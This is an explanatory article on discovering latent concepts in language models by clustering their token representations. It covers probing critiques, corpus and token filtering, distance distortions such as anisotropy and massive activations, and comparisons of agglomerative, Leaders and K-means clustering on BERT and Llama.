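# Discovering Latent Concepts in Language Model Representations by Clustering

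## What a latent concept is and why researchers cluster representations

Latent concept discovery is a way to study what a language model has learned about language. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes for the words, and groups the vectors that lie close together. Each group is a candidate concept. If the words in a group name places in Germany, or are superlatives ending in "-est", the researcher has some reason to think that the model's vectors encode that property. Researchers developed the approach between 2020 and 2022 in studies of BERT, a model from Google, and have since applied it to models of computer code and to larger models such as Llama and Qwen.

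A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes a new vector for each token, using the tokens around it. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and each of its vectors holds 768 numbers. A token's vector at a given layer is its *contextual representation*. The same word gets different vectors in different sentences, as "bark" does in a sentence about a dog and one about a tree. *Encoder* models such as BERT read the whole sentence at once, so a vector can reflect words on both sides. *Decoder* models such as Llama read left to right and predict the next token, so a vector reflects only the token itself and those before it. *Clustering* divides a set of points into groups of near neighbours without labels to learn from. The analyst often fixes the number of groups, usually written K,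 in advance.

### Probing and the complaint against it

Before clustering, the standard tool for this kind of question was the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. A trained model *f* has a representation *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) of input *x* at layer *l*. The researcher takes a second dataset in which people have labelled some property *z*, such as each word's part of speech, and trains a classifier *g* to predict *z* from *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) without changing *f*. If *g* predicts well, researchers usually conclude that layer *l* carries information about parts of speech.

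Probes can do fairly well even on the vectors of a model with random weights, so an accuracy of 87.8% is hard to interpret without a baseline. A probe may also memorise which label goes with which word. Belinkov describes how Hewitt and Liang checked for this in 2019. They trained the same probe again on random labels and subtracted its accuracy from the original accuracy. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*. Non-linear probes often had high accuracy but low selectivity, which suggests that much of their success came from memorising.

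The objection that motivates the clustering work concerns an earlier step, the choice of *z*. A probe can only look for a property that somebody has already thought of and labeled. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, write that probing methods "only track predictability of pre-defined categories". Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, the founding study of the approach, add that the choice of categories introduces the researcher's own bias and can mislead. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) repeat the objection in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, make a related argument about code. They argue that the syntax of programming languages is so regular that a probe can score highly on it without revealing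 anything about the abstractions a model has formed.

Probes are still useful because they let a researcher test for a chosen property even if it affects the vectors only slightly, whereas clustering reveals only properties that shape the distances between vectors. Michael and colleagues criticize clustering for giving the analyst little control and tending to recover whatever dominates the space, such as spelling or word sense. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), who work with clusters, call the two approaches complementary in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*.

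### The working definition

Dalvi and colleagues define a concept loosely as "a group of words that are meaningful", meaning that some linguistic relation holds the group together. They give an example of each kind of relation:

- lexical: words that begin with "anti"
- morphological: verbs in the first person singular
- syntactic: words that occupy a certain position in the sentence
- semantic: names of ice-hockey teams

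A cluster can belong to several of these categories. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence, is both semantic and syntactic. The categories also apply to code with little change. Sharma and colleagues found a lexical cluster of variable names ending in "1" (`tab1`, `sum1`, `ans1`), a syntactic cluster of access modifiers (`public`, `private`, `protected`), and a semantic cluster of mathematical operations (`abs`, `max`, `floor`, `pow`).

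Dalvi and colleagues treat a cluster as only a candidate concept until a person has identified the relation between its words. If nobody can, they call the cluster uninterpretable, though they concede that BERT may well group words by relations that people cannot comprehend. Researchers who use probing choose the categories in advance. Clustering removes that step, but annotators must still decide which groups make sense. An uninterpretable cluster could be an accident of the algorithm or a real regularity that no annotator recognised, and the definition does not distinguish between the two.

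Sajjad and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, use the term "encoded concept" for any cluster, whether or not a human can explain it. They took the word "concept" from computer vision, where researchers were already using concepts to explain image classifiers. A cluster of unrelated words would therefore be an encoded concept but not a latent concept in the earlier sense. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) still start from the same two premises, that a word has different representations in different contexts and that similar representations can be viewed as concepts. They apply these premises to the encoders BERT and RoBERTa and the decoders Llama and Qwen.

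### From word vectors to clusters of contextual representations

Before BERT, researchers had already observed that related words lie close together in vector space. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, and kept one vector per word. Similar words had nearby vectors, and words could be similar in more than one way. "Big" relates to "bigger" as "small" relates to "smaller", and countries relate to their capitals in a similarly regular way. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". On a test of nearly 20,000 such analogies, one of the two networks scored 55% on the semantic questions and 59% on the grammatical ones, counting only exact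 matches as correct. But because each word had only one vector, the same point represented both senses of "bark".

BERT's contextual representations removed that restriction. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) retrieved 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plotted BERT's vector for each occurrence. For "die", the points formed separate clusters by meaning, and within one cluster they lay roughly in order of how many people had died. The team also averaged the vectors for each known sense of a word in a labelled corpus to get one *centroid* per sense, then assigned each new occurrence to the nearest centroid. This scored 71.1 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, against 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense. Distance in BERT's space clearly carries information about meaning, though people had supplied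 the senses beforehand for this test.

Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, clustered the tokens of whole document collections at once, without labels. With BERT, "land" appeared in one cluster with "arrived" and "landed" and in another with "property" and "acres". "Metal" also appeared in separate clusters for chemistry and music. They used the model to find themes in a text collection, not to catalogue what the model had learned.

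Michael and colleagues did ask that question, and their answer sits halfway between a probe and a clustering. They give a classifier a yes/no task, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date and so on), and force it to answer by way of *N* hidden classes:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\mathbf{W}_i \mathbf{x}}\right)$$

Here **x** is a vector that the classifier builds from the model's representations of the phrase, **W**<sub>i</sub> is a row of learned weights for hidden class *i*, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The training labels give only the final yes or no, not the hidden class, so the classifier sorts phrases in whatever way the representations make easy. The class with the largest **W**<sub>i</sub>**x** becomes the phrase's cluster. Because such a classifier might put every phrase in one class, the team added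 two penalties, one for using few classes overall and one for splitting a single phrase between classes. They set *N* to 32.

Some familiar categories emerged without anyone naming them. On a clustering score from 0 to 1, the hidden classes for ELMo, an encoder older than BERT, matched the label "person" at 0.81. BERT's scored 0.48 and tended to group people with countries and nationalities. BERT did better on dates, at 0.70 against ELMo's 0.38. For both models, the hidden classes separated small numbers, up to about seven, from large ones, instead of dividing numbers into cardinals and ordinals as the annotators had.

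When Michael and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on BERT with the full entity labels, its output agreed with those labels at 0.87. When they trained with only the yes/no task, agreement fell to 0.48. For types of grammatical dependency, it fell from 0.84 to 0.22. It seems that one can train a classifier to recover a category from BERT's vectors even if the vectors don't group by that category on their own. Some of the gap may come from the yes/no method, which they warn can miss structure that is there.

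Dalvi and colleagues objected to the yes/no task. They argued that the choice of task influences which classes emerge, and that any trained classifier raises again the question of how much the probe contributes. They instead clustered the raw representations without a task. They hypothesized that the groupings Mikolov's and Coenen's teams had observed are the latent concepts, the information a model has learned about language.

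### One example from start to finish

Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences from a collection of 2018 news and reduced them to about 210,000 tokens. They ran the sentences through BERT and clustered the final-layer vectors into 1,000 groups, using an algorithm that starts from single points and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The "2.4" in "2.4 percent" and the "2.4" in "2.4 million dollars" are separate points because each has its own contextual representation. Two of the clusters consisted of decimal numbers.

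The team then compared the clusters with existing categories. A part-of-speech tagger marks every number as CD, for "cardinal number", and the team counted a cluster as aligned with a category when at least 90% of the cluster's tokens had that category's tag. Both clusters aligned with CD, so this measure does not distinguish them, and a probe trained on part-of-speech labels would not have separated them.

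When people read the numbers in their sentences, they saw that one cluster held percentages, as in "9.6%", and the other held sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". The two clusters merged at the next level up the tree into a single group of decimals. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT represents these numbers in a small hierarchy, grouped first by written form and then by meaning.

A simpler explanation that also fits these results is that BERT's vector for a number may largely reflect the words and symbols next to it, since BERT learned by filling in hidden words from the words around them. According to the annotators' label, the numbers in the money cluster follow a currency symbol and precede a word ending in "-illion". Testing decimals whose use is clear from the wider sentence but not from the adjacent words, as in "inflation fell to 2.4", would help to distinguish the two explanations.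 Michael and colleagues found a different split, in which numbers were grouped by size. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the studies used different versions of BERT and different text, but they suggest that the concepts researchers find depend partly on their methods.

The founding study leaves two questions about the decimals open. It compared layers using automatic tags, which don't capture a split within the CD tag, so the comparison cannot show where in the network that split arises. The study also did not test whether BERT's predictions change when the distinction is removed.

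### The assumption behind the method

Clustering representations to find latent concepts assumes that closeness in vector space reveals what the model has learned. The word-sense results of Coenen and colleagues support this assumption, but several other findings show where it may fail.

Vectors that are close together do not always form useful clusters. Thompson and Mimno got good clusters from the second-to-last layer of GPT-2, an early decoder model, but poor ones from the last layer, where nearly all vectors point in much the same direction. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, produced poor clusters at every layer they tried; one consisted almost entirely of the words "game", "games" and "Game". Yet RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language-understanding tasks, so it is unlikely to have learned less. Dalvi and colleagues, using a different algorithm and a different measure of quality,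 found that RoBERTa's clusters matched parts of speech more often than BERT's did, which suggests that judgments of cluster quality depend heavily on what one expects a good cluster to contain.

Closeness also reflects several kinds of similarity at once. Coenen and colleagues found signs that BERT stores syntax and meaning in separate subspaces (different sets of directions), and a single distance adds up the differences along all of them. Word identity also contributes. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the share of a token's nearest neighbours that are other occurrences of the same word. In texts with a varied vocabulary, this share falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers, which is still about a thousand times what chance would give. A cluster may therefore be tight largely because the same few words recur in it.

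Many tokens don't belong to any clear cluster. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2, Llama and Qwen with a method that accepts only dense regions as clusters and treats the remaining tokens as noise. The median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was about 45%, and the share fell from roughly 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. An algorithm that must assign every token to one of K clusters hides this.

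A model may not use the property that members of a cluster share, even if the cluster is clean and dense. Belinkov raises this objection against probes, and it applies equally to clusters. He cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

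## Choosing the text, the words and the vectors

Before clustering, a researcher chooses a text, decides which of its words to keep, and turns each kept word into a single vector. Each choice limits which concepts the clustering can find.

### The text

The two founding studies, by Dalvi et al. and Sajjad et al., both started with 250,000 sentences of 2018 news, about 5 million tokens. News is full of sums of money and athletes' names, and these formed clusters.

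Researchers who want to explain a particular classifier usually cluster its training data instead. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) did this, as did *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), which used texts such as film reviews and toxic comments. These clusters reflect distinctions that matter for the task, but the datasets are small. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the 2024 team got sparse clusters that didn't form clear concepts. Yu and colleagues used roughly 9,000 to 16,000 examples per task in their 2026 study.

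Specht and colleagues took 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia, cut each off at 128 tokens, and sampled 100,000 token positions. They used the same positions at every layer so that any difference between layers comes from the model, not the sample. They warn that the concepts they found depend on the text. Some were highly specific, and they may have missed others just as specific because the sentences didn't involve them.

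### Which words to keep

Most studies then discard most of the tokens, largely because hierarchical clustering needs memory that grows with the square of the number of vectors. They differ in which tokens they discard:

| Study | Words kept | Vectors clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | seen 2 to 10 times, no closed-class words | about 210,000 |
| Sajjad and colleagues | seen at least 10 times, 10 occurrences of each | about 250,000 |
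| Yu and colleagues, 2024 | seen at least 5 times, up to 20 occurrences of each | varies by task |
| Sharma and colleagues | code tokens seen at most 15,000 times | about 310,000 |
| Specht and colleagues | any token in the sample | 100,000 |

Closed-class words, such as "the", "of" and "she", belong to small, fixed sets. Dalvi's team dropped these words, so their study could not have found a cluster of prepositions, whatever BERT had learned about them.

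Read literally, the filters of the two founding studies overlap only for words seen exactly ten times. Dalvi's description could also mean that the team kept ten occurrences of each common word and dropped the rest. The 2024 team, which includes Dalvi and Sajjad, describe their own cap of 20 as in line with it. But the counts make the literal reading more likely. Sajjad's team found about 25,000 different words seen at least ten times in a sample of the same size. Keeping ten occurrences of each would already give 250,000 vectors, more than the 210,000 that Dalvi's team report. If the literal reading is right, Dalvi's team clustered only words that occur at most twice per million, which favours names and unusual word forms over everyday vocabulary.

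Specht's sample is very different because it includes common words and punctuation as often as they occur in running text. This may help explain why Specht's team classed 45% of the concepts in Llama and 53% of those in Qwen as purely syntactic, while 152 of the 174 labels that annotators produced for Dalvi's clusters were semantic. The models, clustering methods and labelling schemes also differ, so the sampling is at best part of the reason.

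Capping the occurrences of each word keeps a few frequent words from dominating the clusters. Sajjad's 1,000 clusters hold 250 vectors on average, and no word supplies more than ten, so a cluster of average size must contain at least 25 different words. Sharma's team found that without a limit, frequent code tokens such as `int`, `{` and `;` produced large, uninformative clusters. They removed those tokens and then discarded any cluster with more than 15,000 members. This makes their catalogue easier to read, but it leaves out some of the most common elements of code.

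A cap can also leave out rare senses. The 2024 team justify their cap by assuming that a word has at most 20 "facets", but a random sample of 20 uses may not include them all. If 5% of a word's uses have a rare sense, a sample of 20 misses that sense 36% of the time, and a sample of 10 misses it 60% of the time. Both the 2026 study by Yu and colleagues and *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reuse the 2024 filter to compare their methods with the earlier one. This makes the comparison fair, but none of the methods can find a concept that the filter excludes.

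### One vector per word

A tokenizer may split a word into pieces, each with its own vector. The founding studies wanted one vector per word, so Dalvi's team averaged the vectors of the pieces. If a tokenizer splits "unkindly" into "un", "kind" and "ly", the word's vector is

$$v(\text{unkindly}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(v(\text{un}) + v(\text{kind}) + v(\text{ly})\right)$$

Words that share a piece therefore share part of their average, which brings their vectors closer together, especially in lower layers, where context has changed the pieces least. Sajjad and colleagues found clusters of such words in all seven of their models. In the most extreme case, 48% of clusters matched on a shared string of letters. Multilingual models had the most, which the team attributes to tokenizers that cut English words into more and smaller pieces. Some of these clusters reflect the tokenizer more than what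 the model has learned of English.

Averaging works less well for decoder models. A decoder's vector for "un" doesn't reflect the "kindly" that follows, so the average mixes that vector with one that reflects the whole word. Specht's team avoid this by clustering the pieces themselves, though many of their clusters then consist of word fragments.

For tasks that label a whole text, such as deciding whether a review is positive, researchers need a vector that represents the text. BERT adds a classification token to the start of every input, and the classifier takes that token's final-layer vector as input. In a decoder, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole input, so Yu and colleagues use that vector for Llama and Qwen.

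The 2024 team clustered classification tokens together with ordinary words, so a cluster could contain either or both. The team kept every classification token but at most 20 vectors for any other word. A dataset of nearly 14,000 film reviews therefore has nearly 14,000 classification vectors. A cluster of classification tokens is in effect a cluster of texts, and to interpret one, the team printed five randomly chosen texts from it.

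### Why distances can mislead

The founding studies measured the distance between two vectors *x* and *y* as the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences along every dimension:

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

This treats all dimensions alike, so a dimension with very large differences can outweigh hundreds of others. Language models do have such dimensions. Their vectors also tend to point in much the same direction, a property called *anisotropy*. Researchers measure it as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction:

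$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\cos(x,y), \qquad \cos(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so one can calculate each dimension's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for four models with 768 dimensions each. At layer 11 of BERT, the average similarity was 0.51, and one dimension contributed 88% of it. At the same layer of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and one dimension contributed over 99%.

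A shared direction and a dominant dimension cause different problems, as a made-up example with three dimensions shows. Suppose that the first two numbers in each vector reflect meaning and the third is a large number with little to do with it:

- cat = (3, 1, 100)
- dog = (3, 2, 108)
- Tuesday = (−3, −1, 101)

The squared distance from "cat" to "dog" is 0 + 1 + 64 = 65, and from "cat" to "Tuesday" it is 36 + 4 + 1 = 41. A clustering algorithm would therefore tend to put "cat" with "Tuesday". There are several common remedies:

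| Treatment | cat to dog | cat to Tuesday | Nearer to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 41 | Tuesday |
| Centring (subtract the average vector) | 65 | 41 | Tuesday |
| Length normalization (scale every vector to length 1) | 0.00008 | 0.0040 | dog |
| Centring, then length normalization | 3.1 | 2.3 | Tuesday |
| Standardization (centre, then divide each dimension by its standard deviation) | 5.7 | 7.2 | dog |
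| Removing the third dimension | 1 | 40 | dog |

Centring never changes Euclidean distances, because it moves every vector by the same amount, so a shared offset does not harm the founding studies' method. The offset does matter for cosine similarity and length normalization, which both depend on where the origin is. Length normalization works here because the third number is large for all three words, so scaling makes it nearly equal across them. Centring first removes the large shared value but leaves the differences between the words, which then dominate again.

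### How large the effect is in real models

The offset is large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the vectors of each word and compares the spread of those averages with their distance from the origin. The spread is only 0.3 times that distance in GPT-2's last layer, and 0.6 to 0.7 times in the deeper layers of Gemma-2, a newer decoder from Google. This crowding may blur the boundaries between clusters. The 2024 team trained a classifier to predict which cluster a BERT vector belonged to. It was right every time in lower layers but only 68% of the time in the last layer of the film-review model. The correct cluster was among its top five predictions 94% of the time, which suggests that neighbouring clusters lie very close together.

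To see how far a few dimensions control Euclidean distance, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions with the most variance and calculated how much of the variation in the original distances the remaining ones explained. With one dimension removed, the rest explained 99% in BERT's layer 12 but only 43% in layer 11. With three removed, the rest explained 0.2% in GPT-2's layer 9. If both teams used the same version of BERT, the layer 12 result is fairly reassuring for the founding study, whose annotators read clusters from BERT's last layer. Comparisons between layers are less reliable, because one dimension could make layer 11 look different from its neighbours.

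The dominant dimensions respond mostly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Dalvi's word filter would have removed full stops because they are too frequent, so it probably reduced the problem by accident.

In larger decoder models, the vectors of a few tokens contain enormous values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values up to about 2,600 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the median magnitude is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values they examined at a layer were this extreme. These extreme values occurred in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A cluster of such tokens would reflect their position and reveal little about their meaning.

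These extreme tokens can also distort the vectors of all the others. If one token in every 128 has a value of 2,600 in some dimension, the average in that dimension is about 20. Centring subtracts this average, which leaves every ordinary token with a value of about −20 there, a hundred times the median magnitude. The ordinary tokens' vectors then all point partly in the same direction, even after length normalization. It is safer to drop the extreme tokens before centring.

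A setting that researchers may barely notice can change which tokens have extreme values. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the massive values in Mistral-7B normally appear at the first full stop, but adding a special beginning-of-text token moves them to that token.

### Whether to correct the vectors

Specht and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and don't mention centring. Sajjad's team left the vectors unchanged. They considered shrinking them to save memory, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They decided against it because it might lose information and they wanted to "stay true" to the original space. Dalvi's team suggested that taking principal components into account might allow a more controlled analysis.

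Researchers use PCA in two opposite ways. They keep the directions with the most variance to save memory, which would preserve the dominant dimensions, or remove those directions to correct the geometry. Both uses discard information, but Sajjad's objection concerns the memory-saving one.

Leaving the vectors unchanged also favors some dimensions, because Euclidean distance gives the most weight to those that vary most. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominate distances can matter little to the model. Setting them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Llama 2, by contrast, needs its massive values. When Sun's team set four of them to zero, average accuracy on a set of tasks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their average values left accuracy unchanged. Because these values are nearly constant, they carry almost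 no information that distinguishes one text from another, so removing them before clustering should lose little.

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested corrections by comparing the models' similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings. Standardization was the most reliable correction. Centring helped in most layers but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few dimensions still varied far more than the rest, as in the example above. Removing the top principal components usually helped, but the result depended on how many were removed. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) raises the same objection to removing components and instead uses whitening, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction.

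However, agreement with human ratings does not guarantee better clusters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites Ait-Saada and Nadif, who found that a more even geometry did not necessarily improve clustering, and Mickus and colleagues, who found a trade-off between evenness and well-separated clusters. These results concern vectors for whole texts, but there is reason to expect something similar for words. If the vectors form distinct groups, they vary most along the directions that separate the groups, and whitening shrinks those directions.

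## Grouping the vectors with hierarchical clustering or K-means

The first studies used *agglomerative hierarchical clustering*, which builds clusters by repeatedly merging smaller ones. It runs out of memory at a few hundred thousand tokens. Some later studies instead use K-means, which can process several times as many. Both algorithms try to keep the vectors in a cluster close to their centroid, but they return different clusters, and it is hard to tell which ones better reflect what a model has learned.

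### Merging clusters with Ward's criterion

The *sum of squares* of a cluster is the total squared distance from its vectors to its centroid, so a tight cluster has a small one. Merging clusters *A* and *B*, with centroids μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub>, raises the overall sum of squares by

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

where |*A*| is the number of vectors in *A*. Under the criterion that Joe Ward published in 1963, the algorithm always makes the merge with the lowest cost. The numbers 0, 1, 5, 7 and 20 can stand in for five vectors, each of which starts as its own cluster:

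| Merge | Cost | Clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1 | 0.5 | {0, 1}, {5}, {7}, {20} |
| 5 with 7 | 2 | {0, 1}, {5, 7}, {20} |
| {0, 1} with {5, 7} | 30.25 | {0, 1, 5, 7}, {20} |
| {0, 1, 5, 7} with 20 | 224.45 | {0, 1, 5, 7, 20} |

Merging two single values increases the within-cluster sum of squares by half their squared difference, which is 0.5 for 0 and 1. Before the third merge, the clusters are {0, 1}, {5, 7} and {20}, with centroids 0.5, 6 and 20. Merging the first two adds (2 × 2 / 4) × 5.5² = 30.25, while merging {5, 7} with {20} would add (2 × 1 / 3) × 14², or about 131.

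With *n* vectors, the algorithm makes *n* − 1 merges, which form a tree. To get K clusters, the researcher undoes the last K − 1 merges. In the example, K = 3 gives {0, 1}, {5, 7} and {20}. The tree also shows which clusters are siblings. Dalvi and colleagues used this to see that BERT's clusters of percentages and sums of money belonged to one larger group of decimals.

Ward's algorithm never revisits a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree. Murtagh and Legendre (2011) explain in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* that nobody knows a fast way to find the grouping with the smallest possible sum of squares, and that Ward's merges are a practical approximation. They also warn that common software contains two versions of the algorithm, one that expects squared distances as input and one that expects plain distances. With the wrong input, the software still returns a tree, but it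 may differ from the one Ward's criterion gives.

### Why it runs out of memory

To find the cheapest merge, the usual implementation stores a cost for every pair of clusters. After merging *A* and *B*, it can calculate the cost of joining the result to any other cluster *C* from three stored costs, without returning to the vectors:

$$\Delta(A\cup B,\,C)=\frac{(|A|+|C|)\,\Delta(A,C)+(|B|+|C|)\,\Delta(B,C)-|C|\,\Delta(A,B)}{|A|+|B|+|C|}$$

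In the example, the cost of joining {0, 1} to 5 is (2 × 12.5 + 2 × 8 − 0.5) / 3 = 13.5.

The update takes little compute, but the table takes a lot of memory. 200,000 vectors form about 20 billion pairs, and storing an 8-byte number for each pair takes 160 GB. The vectors themselves (768 numbers of 4 bytes each) need only about 0.6 GB. Actual programs use more than this minimum. Yu and colleagues measured 229 GB for 200,000 vectors, and their runs failed at larger sizes. Dalvi and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues both give about 400 GB. The figures probably differ because of how the software stores the table, since a full square table that lists every pair twice would need 320 GB.

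Doubling the number of vectors quadruples the size of the table. One dataset discussed below has 906,000 tokens, for which the table would hold about 410 billion pairs and take up 3.3 terabytes.

The limit comes from storing the table, not from Ward's criterion. Murtagh and Legendre describe "stored data" versions that keep only the vectors and calculate distances as needed. These would fit in ordinary memory, but their running time would still grow at least as fast as the square of the number of vectors.

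### K-means and the Leaders algorithm

K-means tries to minimize the same sum of squares for a fixed number of clusters, but it doesn't build a tree:

1. Choose K starting centroids.
2. Assign each vector to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

No step can increase the sum of squares, so the procedure eventually settles, though sometimes on a poor answer. For example, suppose K = 2 and the data are four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high. If the starting centroids are the two left corners, K-means groups the top two corners together and the bottom two together, then stops with a sum of squares of 16. Grouping the left two together and the right two together would give 1. Researchers therefore run K-means from several sets of starting centroids and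 keep the best result. Many also use k-means++, which tends to spread the starting centroids out. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), a review of methods that turn speech into discrete units, describes k-means++ as the usual choice in that field.

K-means compares each vector with K centroids instead of with every other vector. For 906,000 vectors and 600 clusters, one pass takes about 544 million distance calculations, while comparing every pair of vectors would take about 410 billion.

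The *Leaders algorithm* is a compromise that shrinks the data before building a tree. It goes through the vectors once. A vector within a chosen distance τ of an earlier leader joins that leader's group, and any other vector becomes a new leader. The algorithm then replaces each group with its centroid, and Ward's method builds the tree from the centroids. The result depends on the order of the data. With τ = 4, reading the example values in the order 0, 1, 5, 7, 20 gives the groups {0, 1}, {5, 7} and {20}. If 1 comes first, 5 is close enough to join it, and the groups become {0, 1, 5}, {7} and {20}.

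Writing *N* for the number of vectors, *D* for their dimensions, *M* for the number of groups that Leaders produces and *I* for the number of K-means passes, the costs grow as follows:

| Algorithm | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | N²(D + log N) | N² |
| Leaders, then agglomerative | N² for the first pass, then M²(D + log M) | M² |
| K-means | N × K × D × I | N(D + K) |

K-means doesn't produce a tree, so it can't show that two clusters are siblings. Speech researchers often run K-means first and then merge its clusters hierarchically to reduce their number, as *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* describes. This is the opposite order from Leaders. The same procedure applied to text would produce a tree with K-means clusters at its lowest level.

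### Comparing the algorithms on BERT

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani compared the three algorithms in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (2024). Nobody knows the correct set of concepts in a model, so they fine-tuned BERT to label words with known tags, so that they would know roughly what the clusters should contain. They used one of three tag sets: 48 parts of speech, 73 semantic tags (such as "person" or "day of week"), or 1,272 categories from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. Fine-tuning reshapes the upper layers around the tags, so a good algorithm should find clusters in those layers that match the tags.

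The team set K to 600 at every layer and ran K-means with 10 restarts. For alignment, they required 95% of a cluster's words to share a tag (θ = 0.95), up from 90% in the founding study, and considered only clusters with more than five different words. They also measured category coverage, the share of tags that at least one cluster aligned with. In the results for BERT's last layer, each cell gives alignment and then coverage, in percent:

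| Tags | Agglomerative, sample | K-means, same sample | Leaders, all data | K-means, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 47.8 / 60.0 | 60.2 / 60.0 | 62.0 / 71.1 | 68.3 / 75.5 |
| CCG | 67.2 / 22.6 | 70.5 / 23.6 | 73.5 / 25.5 | 76.8 / 25.9 |
| Semantic | 46.8 / 50.7 | 58.8 / 59.7 | 58.2 / 61.2 | 68.0 / 67.2 |

The samples contained 222,000 to 245,000 tokens, about as many as agglomerative clustering could process within the team's 500 GB memory limit. The full datasets contained 797,000 to 923,000 tokens.

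On equal data, K-means produced more aligned clusters for all three tag sets, although the difference for CCG was small. Using all the data improved its results further. For parts of speech, going from 245,000 to 906,000 tokens raised alignment by 8 points and coverage by more than 15. K-means also took less time and far less memory. It clustered the 906,000 tokens in about 9 hours with 13.6 GB, while agglomerative clustering took nearly 14 hours and 450 GB for the 245,000-token sample. Leaders used almost as much memory as agglomerative clustering because the team chose τ to leave as many centroids as would fit. It took 14 hours, not counting the search for that τ.

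The results were similar for two related encoders. In the last layer of RoBERTa, 56.8% of K-means clusters aligned with parts of speech, compared with 51.7% for Leaders and 37.8% for agglomerative clustering. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version, the figures were about 56% for both K-means and Leaders and 44% for agglomerative clustering. However, K-means and Leaders ran on the full dataset in these comparisons, while agglomerative clustering ran only on the sample.

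### Larger models and phrases

Hawasly and colleagues then applied K-means to Llama-2-7B and its chat version, without fine-tuning either model on tags. At layer 20 of the base model, 27.5% of clusters aligned with a part of speech, and these covered 55.6% of the tags. The chat version scored lower than the base model in early layers but slightly higher in later ones.

To test whether the amount of data mattered, they also removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the dataset. Alignment fell to 22.2% and coverage to 28.9%, and the team interpret this as evidence for clustering the full dataset. But filtering out common words can also remove nearly all the determiners, pronouns and prepositions, which could explain much of the drop in coverage. Keeping a random half of the tokens would have been a cleaner test of dataset size.

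Another experiment used BERT fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment. The team looked for phrases of two to five words as well as single words, because the evidence for a sentiment is often a phrase, such as "the acting is great". K-means clusters contained many more phrases than agglomerative ones, and some were clearly positive or negative. Both algorithms place everything they receive in some cluster, so K-means may have produced the higher count only because it could process more phrases. The team present the phrase and Llama results as preliminary, and they did not compare the algorithms on Llama.

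### Whether the scoring favours K-means

Fine-tuning on a set of tags may make the vectors easier for K-means to group. A classifier that uses the last layer works best when words with the same tag lie close together and far from other words, so training is likely to produce the compact groups that K-means assumes. Groups may be less compact in a model that has only been pretrained.

Hawasly and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. K-means and Leaders used the same full datasets at layers 10, 11 and 12, and the lead of K-means in alignment grew towards the last layer for every tag set:

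| Tags | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | −0.4 | +3.1 | +6.3 |
| CCG | −3.8 | −3.0 | +3.3 |
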